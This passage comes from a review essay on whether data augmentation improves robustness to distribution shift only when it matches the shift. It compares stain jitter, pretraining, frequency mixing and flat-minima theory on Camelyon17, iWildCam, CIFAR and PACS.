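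In the linear model with unlimited examples, by contrast, randomising every domain feature was worse than no augmentation. It did help in the simulations with few domains and few examples, which the real datasets may resemble more closely. BirdCalls, for example, has only nine training microphones and 2,089 training clips. Gao and colleagues also applied the augmentation with a probability between 50% and 90%, so some examples kept their natural backgrounds, and the networks could still learn something about habitat from them.

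Pasting anywhere removes useful information, so it is not a match by the strict definition, and its success counts against "only if". It is more natural to call it a partial match, because it does vary the misleading features. Most real augmentations are probably partial matches, but the strict claim doesn't allow for them.

### Colour and stain on Camelyon17

Stain jitter raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by 25 points, but Wiles and colleagues reported that colour jitter was harmful on the same dataset. Both augmentations change colour, which is one of the main differences between the hospitals. If changing colour were enough to match the shift, it would be very hard to explain why one augmentation helped and the other did harm.

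The two augmentations change colour in different ways. Ordinary colour jitter alters properties such as brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which are convenient for describing photographs. Stain jitter starts from the physics of the slide. Each dye absorbs a fixed proportion of the light for every unit of dye, so the light that gets through falls exponentially with the amount. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, from which a program can estimate how much of each dye is present:

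dye amounts = −log(pixel) × M⁻¹

new pixel = exp(−(α × dye amounts + β) × M)

M is a table of how strongly each dye absorbs red, green and blue light. The program draws α at random between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, and β between −σ and σ, where σ is the strength. At a strength of 0.1, α can raise the amount of dye by up to 10%. Where 25% of the light originally got through, 10% more dye would reduce that to about 22%. The nuclei become a slightly darker blue, whereas a large change in hue could turn them green.

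Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, defined a weak and a strong version of each kind of colour change. The strong range is four times the weak one for stain jitter (0.2 against 0.05) and ten times for hue and saturation. "Colour augmentation" can therefore mean anything from a barely visible change to a drastic one.

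*Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) compared several colour changes on Camelyon17, all with DenseNet-121 trained from scratch. The second column of figures is the variation between five runs.

| Training | Accuracy on new hospital | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63.9 | 11.3 |
| AdvST | 56.4 | 7.1 |
| Easiest stain changes | 71.4 | 12.7 |
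| Stain jitter, strength 0.05 | 80.4 | 6.6 |
| RandStainNA | 85.2 | 6.7 |
| Stain jitter, strength 0.2 | 88.4 | 7.3 |
| Hardest stain changes | 93.9 | 1.6 |

AdvST searches for the changes in ordinary colour, contrast and sharpness that are hardest for the network. RandStainNA, which is designed for stained tissue, varies colours at random in another colour space. The last row is Hong's method, which searches for the hardest changes in the dyes' colours and amounts, within limits estimated from the training images.

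Hong concludes that changes must be specific to staining to help rather than hurt. The table supports the claim that stain-specific changes help better than it supports the claim that other changes hurt. AdvST scored 7.5 points below the baseline, but with so much variation and only five runs, the gap could be due to chance. AdvST also changes more than colour, so its poor result can't show that ordinary colour jitter is harmful.

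The choice of stain changes matters as well as the colour space. The easiest and the hardest changes alter the same properties, but their results differ by more than 22 points. The easiest changes are those that keep the network's error low, so they may mostly produce images from which the network has little left to learn. Someone who knew only that both methods varied the stain would have had no reason to expect such a difference.

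### Realistic colours

Stain jitter evidently can help despite producing occasional unrealistic colours, so such colours may not be enough to explain the harm that Wiles and colleagues reported. *Stain Consistency Learning* (2023) compares several methods by eye and finds that stain jitter gives the most varied colours but also the most unrealistic images, especially when the original slide was poorly stained. The comparison exaggerates the problem because it applied jitter four times in a row at a fairly high strength.

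Tellez and colleagues state a different condition, that the augmented colours should include all the colours in both the training and the test images. This allows extra colours that no laboratory produces. They also suggest that most of the useful information in these slides is in the shapes, not the colours. If so, a network could learn to ignore colour without losing much, and unrealistic colours would do little harm, much like unrealistic values of a misleading feature in the linear model. The condition doesn't explain why ordinary colour jitter should fail, though, because a wide enough range of ordinary colour changes would probably also cover the test colours.

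People can also misjudge what is realistic. Tellez and colleagues set their ranges by looking at the augmented images. Hong measured how much the dyes varied across 1,000 training images and set limits that included nearly all of that variation. These limits allow the amount of dye to fall almost to zero or nearly double, a far wider range than strong stain jitter allows. Part of the benefit of stronger jitter may therefore be that it comes closer to the real variation.

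Hong's method comes with a statistical guarantee that each measured property of the stain at a new hospital will fall within its limit with at least 95% confidence. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the finite-domain effect applies here too. The 1,000 images come from only three hospitals, so they show how staining varies within those hospitals but give just three examples of how it varies between hospitals.

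### Baselines and chance

The studies also report different performance on Camelyon17 without augmentation. The table compares their results for standard recipes that include ordinary colour changes.

| Study | Network | No augmentation | Augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 65.2 | RandAugment | 75.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 70.8 | RandAugment | 82.0 |
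| Jeon and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 82.8 | Four recipes | 72.1 to 77.2 |

The augmented networks of Gao and colleagues and of Jeon and colleagues both reached about 75% accuracy on Camelyon17. This was a gain of ten points in one study and a loss of more than five in the other, mainly because the baselines were nearly 18 points apart. Whether generic augmentation "helps" on this dataset therefore depends at least as much on the baseline as on the augmentation.

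The baselines differ partly because they are unusually unstable. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new one. Strong augmentation greatly reduced this spread but did not eliminate it. Judging from Gao and colleagues' figures, individual runs typically varied by about 12 points without augmentation and about four with stain jitter. Gao and colleagues therefore averaged 20 runs. Wiles and colleagues used only five, and an average of five runs without augmentation could easily be off by five points.

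Training settings also matter. Gao and colleagues noticed that the learning rate changed how accuracy on familiar hospitals related to accuracy on the new one, so they used the same rate for every method. Wiles and colleagues chose the rate separately for each method. Results for stain jitter also vary between studies, with accuracy reaching 90.5% in Gao and colleagues' experiments at a strength between 0.05 and 0.1, but only 80.4% in Hong's at 0.05, although both trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch.

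The puzzle therefore has several possible explanations. The 2021 study tested a different kind of colour change from stain jitter, used a different network (ResNet-50), and compared single operations with the average operation instead of the baseline. We can't tell from the published results how much each difference contributed. One way to find out would be to train one network with ordinary jitter and stain jitter, each at several strengths, with at least 20 runs per setting.

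Such an experiment would also need to describe each augmentation in more detail than its name gives. "Colour" is too vague to define a match here, and even "stain" doesn't specify the range of the changes or how the program chooses among them. A useful prediction would specify both in advance. For example, it could require the augmented dye amounts to cover those measured in unlabelled slides from the new hospital.

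### Networks with more pretraining

A network already trained on many images may gain less from an augmentation that matches the shift. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a large CLIP model further on each task, with and without targeted augmentation.

| | No augmentation | Targeted augmentation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 1.1 |
| iWildCam | 43.5 | 45.5 | 2.0 |

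The gain on Camelyon17 is tiny compared with the 25 points for the smaller network, but there was little room for improvement. Augmentation still cut the error rate from 4.0% to 2.9%, removing more than a quarter of the errors, compared with nearly three-quarters for the smaller network. On iWildCam there was plenty of room for improvement, so the small gain there suggests that the model had already learned from pretraining some of what it would otherwise learn from augmentation.

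*Connect Later* compares ordinary training with training that starts from a network pretrained on unlabelled data. One of its tasks is to classify astronomical objects, such as supernovae, by how their brightness changes over time. The labelled objects are mostly near and bright, while the test objects are often distant and faint. The targeted augmentation calculates how a near object would look from further away.

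| | Ordinary training | With targeted augmentation | Pretrained | Pretrained, with targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 65.2 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| iWildCam | 30.4 | 36.1 | 31.2 | 36.9 |
| Astronomy | 61.3 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 79.9 |

Pretraining cut the benefit of matching augmentation from 25 points to 3.5 on Camelyon17, left it the same on iWildCam, and nearly doubled it in astronomy. The paper's explanation for the astronomy result is that pretraining organises the examples within each domain, and the augmentation then connects the domains to each other.

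On Camelyon17, pretraining alone did slightly better than stain jitter alone. The pretraining used generic augmentations such as crops, so a network can do well in a new hospital without any augmentation designed for stain. But this isn't a clean counterexample to "only if", because *Connect Later* covers settings in which developers also have unlabelled examples from the new domain, and a network that has already processed slides from the new hospital has been exposed to its colours.

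The choice between generic augmentations also matters less after pretraining. With their default network, Liu and colleagues reached 91.8% on Camelyon17 with MixUp and 82.0% with RandAugment. Averaged over seven other pretrained networks, the two were almost level, at 90.6% and 91.1%. Gao and colleagues had found RandAugment six points ahead of MixUp in networks trained from scratch. So a ranking of augmentations from one network can be wrong for another, even when the hospitals are the same.

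### Borrowing the shift from other domains

Targeted augmentation requires someone to know what to vary. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this requirement in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* by using the same method for every dataset. The method takes the variation from real images in other domains, so nobody has to decide whether the shift involves stain, background or noise.

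Their method relies on the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Amplitudes mostly determine overall colour and texture, while phases determine outlines. The method has three steps:

1. Mix some of the image's amplitudes with those of an image from another domain, and keep the original phases. The result has the same outlines but some of the other domain's style.
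2. Separately, blend the two original images pixel by pixel.
3. Blend the results of the first two steps.

The label is still that of the first image. The table gives scores on new domains for networks that all started from pretrained weights, according to the paper.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 |
| Pixel blending only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 |
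| Amplitude mixing only | 34.2 | 95.3 | 35.1 |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3 | 38.3 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that 96.3% on Camelyon17 is far above RandAugment's 75%, but the RandAugment network did not have that pretraining. Augmentation added 4.9 points to the accuracy of the same pretrained network. The full method beat the hand-designed augmentations on Camelyon17 and BirdCalls, but on iWildCam it scored 36.3, slightly below the 36.5 that Gao and colleagues reached by pasting animals and the 36.9 in *Connect Later*.

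The method is a borderline case for the "only if" claim. Nobody chose a shifted attribute, but the changes come from real differences between domains, so they are likely to resemble the way a new domain differs. For these three datasets, Wang and colleagues took the images for mixing only from training domains.

Pixel blending alone lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 by more than 21 points, yet adding it to amplitude mixing raised accuracy by one point. If both results are right, testing an augmentation alone can be a poor way to predict its effect in combination. A simpler explanation may be that the networks trained with pixel blending alone were not pretrained. Their score on Camelyon17 is almost identical to the one Gao and colleagues got for MixUp without pretraining (69.4), and the scores on iWildCam are also very close (29.1 and 28.9).

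Wang and colleagues also measured a ratio of error rates that might predict whether an augmentation will succeed. They trained classifiers to tell groups of augmented images apart and took a high error rate to mean that the groups were similar. A good augmentation should make tumours from different hospitals hard to tell apart, but keep tumours in one hospital easy to tell from normal tissue in another. The ratio of the first error rate to the second should therefore be high.

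| | iWildCam ratio | Camelyon17 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.33 | 7.50 |
| RandAugment | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Augmentation from Gao and colleagues | 4.03 | 7.25 |
| Full method | 4.16 | 40.0 |

On iWildCam, the ratio correctly separates the weaker augmentations from the stronger ones. On Camelyon17, it wrongly implies that RandAugment should be much worse than no augmentation and that stain jitter should make no difference. Several of these ratios divide by error rates of only 0.2% to 0.4%, so small measurement errors could change them a lot. The ratio may still be useful where the groups are harder to tell apart.

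On Camelyon17, DenseNet-121, a small network by current standards, reached 96.3% accuracy at the new hospital in the 2025 study and 93.9% in Hong's 2026 study. CLIP had already reached 96.0% in 2023 without any stain augmentation, so the dataset now leaves little room to show the benefit of matching augmentation to the shift. On iWildCam, the 2025 method scored 36.3 and CLIP with targeted augmentation scored 45.5, so new cameras remain a much harder test than new hospitals.

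## Gains from augmentations that do not resemble the shift

Gao and colleagues found that erasing patches of wildlife photographs improved results at new cameras, even though it does not resemble moving a camera. One explanation for such results is that augmentation may work, whatever the shift, as regularisation, which is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its examples too closely. If regularisation alone improves accuracy on shifted data, the strict "only if" claim is false.

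Regularisation could help by discouraging memorisation. A network trained on only ten pictures of hearts can label them all correctly by memorising an accidental detail of each, such as one bright pixel. Rotating the pictures moves the pixel, so the network has to rely on something all hearts share, such as their outline, which also works for blue hearts. Something similar happened in the small-sample simulations of Gao and colleagues, where redrawing irrelevant features lowered the error on new domains. Regularisation could also smooth the function the network learns. A network that gives the same answer to slightly different versions of a picture may do better on unfamiliar pictures, whatever makes them unfamiliar.

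Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, express the idea about memorisation as a bound on the gap between a model's error on new examples and its error on the augmented training examples:

gap ≤ R × (distribution change + memorisation + sensitivity)

distribution change = √(2 × KL(original data ‖ augmented data))

memorisation = √(2 × I(training data; model) / m)

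KL measures how much two distributions differ. I is mutual information, here how much the trained model reveals about its training examples, and m is the number of examples. Sensitivity is how much the model depends on the particular random alterations it was trained on, and R reflects how widely the model's loss varies. Stronger augmentation can reduce memorisation but tends to increase the other two terms, so Bouyahia and colleagues expect moderate augmentation to work best. The bound assumes that new examples come from the original distribution, so it can explain in-distribution gains but not gains under a shift.

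### Recognising rotated pictures

*How much Data is Augmentation Worth?* (2022) tested whether augmentation can help when it produces pictures that never occur in the data. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues took one photograph from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and made all possible rotations of each photograph a separate class. They trained a ResNet-18 on one to four random rotations per class and tested it on other rotations of the same photographs.

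The augmentations tested were horizontal flips and random crops. A crop adds a four-pixel blank border to the image, then cuts out a region of the original size at a random position. Neither augmentation can produce a test image, because the test images are rotated photographs, and rotating a photograph never mirrors it or moves it off centre.

Both augmentations helped anyway, and crops helped far more than flips. The researchers plotted the errors on a scale from about 1% to 20% but did not list them. Crops may have done better because they supply more variety. This border allows 81 possible crops of each picture, whereas flipping gives two versions.

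This result refutes the idea that only realistic augmentations help, since position never varies in this dataset. It is weaker evidence against the strict "only if" claim. The network had very few examples, but the training and test angles were both random, so there was no distribution shift.

Unlike the first test, the second included a shift. The researchers kept the ten training photographs but tested on rotations of other CIFAR-10 pictures, so a network trained on a single cat had to recognise different cats. Crops were again especially useful, though the task was hard (the chart's accuracy scale stops at 40%, and guessing would give 10%). But other cats also appear in different parts of the frame, and some face the other way, so crops and flips may partly match this shift.

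### Extra data, invariance and regularisation

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, the full version of the same work, separates three ways augmentation could help: by acting as extra data, by making the network invariant to a change, and by regularising the network.

To measure the value as extra data, the researchers trained networks without augmentation on different numbers of pictures from CINIC-10, a set of nearly 200,000 small photographs in the same classes as CIFAR-10. They fitted a curve to the accuracies:

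accuracy = a × (number of pictures)^(−c) + b

They could then read off how many unaugmented pictures would give the same accuracy as an augmented training set. The table gives this number as a multiple of the 48,000 pictures in that set. For example, 1.88 means 48,000 pictures with flipping gave the same accuracy as about 90,000 without it. A figure below 1 means the augmentation lowered accuracy, and figures above 4 are extrapolations. TrivialAugment applies one operation, drawn at random from a list of 14.

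| Augmentation | CINIC-10 (no shift) | CIFAR-10 (slight shift) | CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Vertical flips | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Colour jitter | 0.93 | 1.08 | More than 100 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | Beyond any amount of data |
| TrivialAugment | 2.12 | 4.78 | Beyond any amount of data |

These results support the matching hypothesis more than the rotation experiment counts against it. Flips and crops helped without a shift but did harm on corrupted pictures. Colour jitter and blur did slight harm without a shift but helped greatly on corrupted pictures, some of which were blurred or had altered brightness or contrast. If augmentation helped mainly by regularising the network, whatever the shift, the augmentations should have ranked similarly in the two columns.

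The size of the contrast is misleading, though. Adding clean images barely improves accuracy on corrupted ones, so a small difference in accuracy can correspond to an enormous number of images. Crops may have lowered that accuracy by only a percentage point or two.

To isolate the effect of invariance, the researchers built networks that always give the same answer to a picture and its mirror image. With small and medium-sized training sets, these networks did worse without augmentation than an ordinary network trained with random flips, so flipping must have had some benefit besides invariance. With more data, the invariant networks caught up.

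The researchers suggest that the other benefit is regularisation through randomness. A network learns in small steps, each based on a batch of pictures, and randomly altering the pictures makes the steps vary more. Many researchers believe that this variation steers training towards flat minima. At a flat minimum, small changes to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) barely increase its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, whereas at a sharp minimum they increase it a lot.

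To test this, the researchers compared fresh random alterations of each picture with four fixed versions that always appeared together in a batch. The fixed versions came from the same augmentation but added no randomness to the training steps. Flatness here is how far the weights can move in a random direction before the loss reaches a set level, so a higher value means flatter.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Variation between steps | Flatness |
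|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Flips and crops, fresh each time | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| Flips and crops, four fixed versions | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| TrivialAugment with flips and crops, fresh each time | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| TrivialAugment with flips and crops, four fixed versions | 14.1 | 10.4 |

Fresh alterations gave flatter minima than no augmentation, while the fixed versions gave sharper ones, so flatness depended on the randomness and not just on how the pictures looked. But fresh flips and crops made no difference to flatness in a different network trained on CIFAR-100 (7.79, against 7.78 without augmentation). The researchers did not test whether flatter networks did better on shifted data, which is the question that matters for the "only if" claim.

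### Nearby copies and flat minima

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, connect flatness to distribution shifts. Their argument has three steps:

1. A small change to a picture alters the network's output slightly, and some small change to the weights would alter the output in the same way. Low loss on all pictures close to a training picture therefore implies low loss for all weights close to the trained ones.
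2. Suppose an augmentation can produce every picture within some distance of the original. A network that fits all the augmented pictures must then be at a minimum with at least a certain flatness. Without augmentation, a network can fit the training pictures at an arbitrarily sharp minimum.
3. A flatter minimum gives a tighter bound on the error under a shift.

In outline, the bound is:

error on shifted data < error on augmented training data + ½ Div(training data, shifted data) + complexity term

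The complexity term shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider area around each image. The argument does not require the augmentation to resemble the shift, so if it is sound, it is the best theoretical case against the "only if" claim.

The bound is weak because of its middle term, half of Div, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If half the training objects are red and half are green, but a third of the test objects are blue, then blue has probability zero in training and one third in the test data. The middle term is therefore at least one third, and the bound can't guarantee an error below 33%, no matter how flat the minimum is. If every test object is blue, the term is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

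Augmentation does not reduce this term, because Div compares the shifted data with the original training data, not the augmented data. Even perfect recolouring would leave it unchanged. The bound leaves out any benefit from matching, so it can't show that matching is unnecessary. It shows only that flatness can reduce a different part of the error.

The condition in the second step also rules out most heuristic augmentations. A CIFAR-10 colour image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Rotating it through every angle traces a curve, which does not fill the region around the point. Shifting and recolouring the image add only a few more dimensions. Random noise in every pixel meets the condition, so the theorem applies to noise but not to rotations, crops or most of RandAugment.

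### Tests of the flat-minima account

Yoo and Yoon used a simpler measure, which was how many augmented pictures were close to the original in any direction. They compared five augmentations under several kinds of shift, including adversarial attacks and changes of domain. Adversarial attacks are tiny changes to a picture that an attacker calculates to cause a mistake. For changes of domain, they used PACS and OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

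The first numeric column shows the share of augmented CIFAR-100 images within a distance of 0.5 from the original. The other columns show accuracy in percent, with the first three for CIFAR-100. StyleAug repaints images in random artistic styles.

| Training | Nearby copies | No shift | Corruptions | Attacks | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | | 64.8 | 41.0 | 1.3 | 79.8 | 68.2 |
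| AugMix | 9.9% | 70.4 | 57.4 | 7.2 | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 74.2 | 53.4 | 4.1 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 74.7 | 64.9 | 9.9 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 49.3 | 37.7 | 1.6 | 64.4 | 44.7 |
| StyleAug | 0% | 38.8 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 83.7 | 64.5 |

On corrupted pictures, the three augmentations with at least some nearby copies beat the baseline and the other two did not. DeepAugment is a useful check because it produces many nearby copies on ImageNet but almost none on CIFAR-100. It cut the error on corrupted ImageNet pictures from 69.4% to 56.7% but made results worse on CIFAR-100. This fits the theory, but DeepAugment may also damage small pictures more than large ones, since it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 15.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by 4.4 on ImageNet.

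Yoo and Yoon also say that denser coverage brings larger gains, but PixMix is a clear exception. Its share of nearby copies was about one eightieth of AugMix's, yet it did better on both corruptions and attacks. That share was almost the same whether "nearby" meant within a distance of 0.01 or 0.5, so nearly all of these copies were probably images that PixMix had barely changed. One such copy in a thousand seems unlikely to have made the learned function much smoother.

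Combining DeepAugment with StyleAug is another exception. On CIFAR-100, neither produces a meaningful number of nearby copies, and each hurt performance when used alone. Together they reached 46.5% on corrupted images, 5.5 points above the baseline, so nearby copies were evidently not necessary for a gain. Variety may have mattered more, or the combination may have resembled the corruptions more closely than either augmentation did alone.

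The attacks give limited evidence. On CIFAR-100, even the best network classified fewer than one in ten attacked pictures correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix all made networks more vulnerable to one type of attack, by between 1.0 and 5.7 points. The theory predicts that they would make networks less vulnerable, and it should apply best to small changes to a picture, such as these attacks.

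The theory fits the results for domain changes poorly. StyleAug had the best score on PACS despite having no nearby copies, and PixMix scored slightly below the baseline. On OfficeHome, only AugMix beat the baseline, by 0.3 points. Matching the shift explains the PACS result better, since the PACS domains differ in artistic style and StyleAug varies style. But OfficeHome also includes artworks and clip art, and StyleAug scored 3.7 points below the baseline there. The PACS comparison may slightly favour StyleAug, because StyleAug received extra tuning.

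Flatness depends on how researchers measure it. On CIFAR-100, DeepAugment produced the flattest minimum by one of the three measures Yoo and Yoon used, but a sharper minimum than the baseline by the other two. Anyone predicting robustness from flatness would have to choose the measure before seeing the accuracies.

### Random augmentation and forgetting

An augmentation can also fail because of how the network learns from it. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (Cho and Chunara, 2025) argues that random augmentation often does poorly because different versions of a picture move the weights in opposite directions, so learning from one version makes the network forget what it learned from another.

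They demonstrated this by training a network on handwritten digits rotated by 45°, then retraining it on digits at a different angle. Accuracy on the original rotation stayed at 98.7% when the angle did not change, but fell to 79.7% when the two angles were 40° apart and to 25.2% when they were 90° apart. The demonstration exaggerates the problem, because ordinary random augmentation mixes the angles throughout training instead of presenting them one after the other.

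To remedy this, they save a copy of the weights at regular intervals. At each interval, they find the 80% of weights that have changed the most since the last copy and replace each with the average of its old and new values. The table gives average accuracy on new domains for networks trained on a single domain. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different locations.

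| | No augmentation | RandAugment | RandAugment with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 46.4 | 49.5 | 58.4 |
| Digits | 49.3 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| OfficeHome | 53.9 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| VLCS | 76.9 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 20.6 | 23.2 | 26.1 |

With weight averaging, RandAugment scored slightly higher on PACS than the best of the methods it was compared with, which scored 57.2%. Several of those methods use what Cho and Chunara call "targeted" augmentation. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Cho and Chunara use the word for augmentations that a program selects according to the network's loss, often because they are difficult.

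On OfficeHome and VLCS, RandAugment went from harmful to helpful although its operations and the shift stayed the same. An augmentation's failure can reflect the training method as well as a poor match to the shift, so the first two columns alone are not enough to conclude that RandAugment does not match these shifts.

However, the results do not show that unmatched augmentation helps, because they do not include a comparison with weight averaging alone, without augmentation. Cho and Chunara describe weight averaging as a regulariser that improves generalisation, so it might have added several points to the baseline too. The gain from RandAugment would then be smaller than it looks.

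### Replies from defenders of matching

Many of these gains may have little to do with the shift. On CIFAR-100, RandAugment raised accuracy by 12.5 points on corrupted images and by 9.4 points on clean ones, so a gain about three-quarters as large appeared without any shift. Such gains are still evidence against the strict claim that augmentation improves generalisation only when it matches the shift, but not against the narrower claim that only matching augmentation reduces the extra accuracy lost because of a shift.

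PixMix cut error on corrupted ImageNet images by 7.9 points but lowered accuracy on clean ones by 2.6 points. In-distribution gains also do not always carry over to shifted data. For example, flips and crops harmed performance on CIFAR-10-C.

The other reply is that the augmentation resembles the shift in a way nobody noticed. In the rotation experiment, turning a small picture by 10° moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about three pixels, which is within the range of the random crops. A slight rotation may therefore be much like a shift in position for a network that detects patterns in small patches. On CIFAR-10-C, changes of perspective helped more than any amount of extra data. They seem unrelated to blur or noise, but the program that makes them also blends neighbouring pixels, which blurs the picture slightly.

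The results on PACS are a better reason to suspect a hidden similarity between augmentation and shift. In Cho and Chunara's experiment, RandAugment without weight averaging raised accuracy on sketches by 15.5 points but lowered it by 5.4 on paintings and by 1.0 on cartoons. If the gain came from general regularisation, accuracy should have risen on all three. Perhaps RandAugment's changes to colour and contrast happen to make photographs more like sketches, but this is a guess made after seeing the result.

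### An experiment to separate the explanations

Computer-drawn shapes would allow a fairer test, because a program can draw the same heart in red and in blue. Researchers could use the distance measure of Mintun and colleagues to calculate how close rotated shapes are to shapes in the missing colour in a network's feature space. Before training anything, they could decide how small that distance must be to count as a match.

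Researchers could train networks on red and green shapes with no augmentation, with recolouring, with rotation, or with weight averaging alone. They would adjust the rotation and the weight averaging until both gave the same in-distribution accuracy and flatness, using a flatness measure chosen beforehand. They would then test every network on new red and green shapes and on blue ones, and use effective robustness to check whether any gain on blue shapes was larger than in-distribution accuracy predicts.

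| Explanation for a gain from rotation | Larger than in-distribution accuracy predicts? | Larger than the gain from weight averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution gain carried over | No | No |
| Flatter minimum | Yes | No |
| Hidden similarity | Yes | Yes |

Repeating the test with a different missing attribute, such as large shapes, would help show whether a gain comes from regularisation or hidden similarity. A gain from regularisation should be about the same whichever attribute is missing, while a gain from hidden similarity should vary with the distances measured beforehand. Testing with larger training sets would also help, because the benefit of discouraging memorisation should shrink as the number of examples grows.

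Rotation would count most strongly against the "only if" claim if it fell beyond the cut-off but still gave a larger gain on blue shapes than in-distribution accuracy predicts. If it also beat weight averaging, neither flatness nor any similarity that the distance measure can detect could explain the gain.
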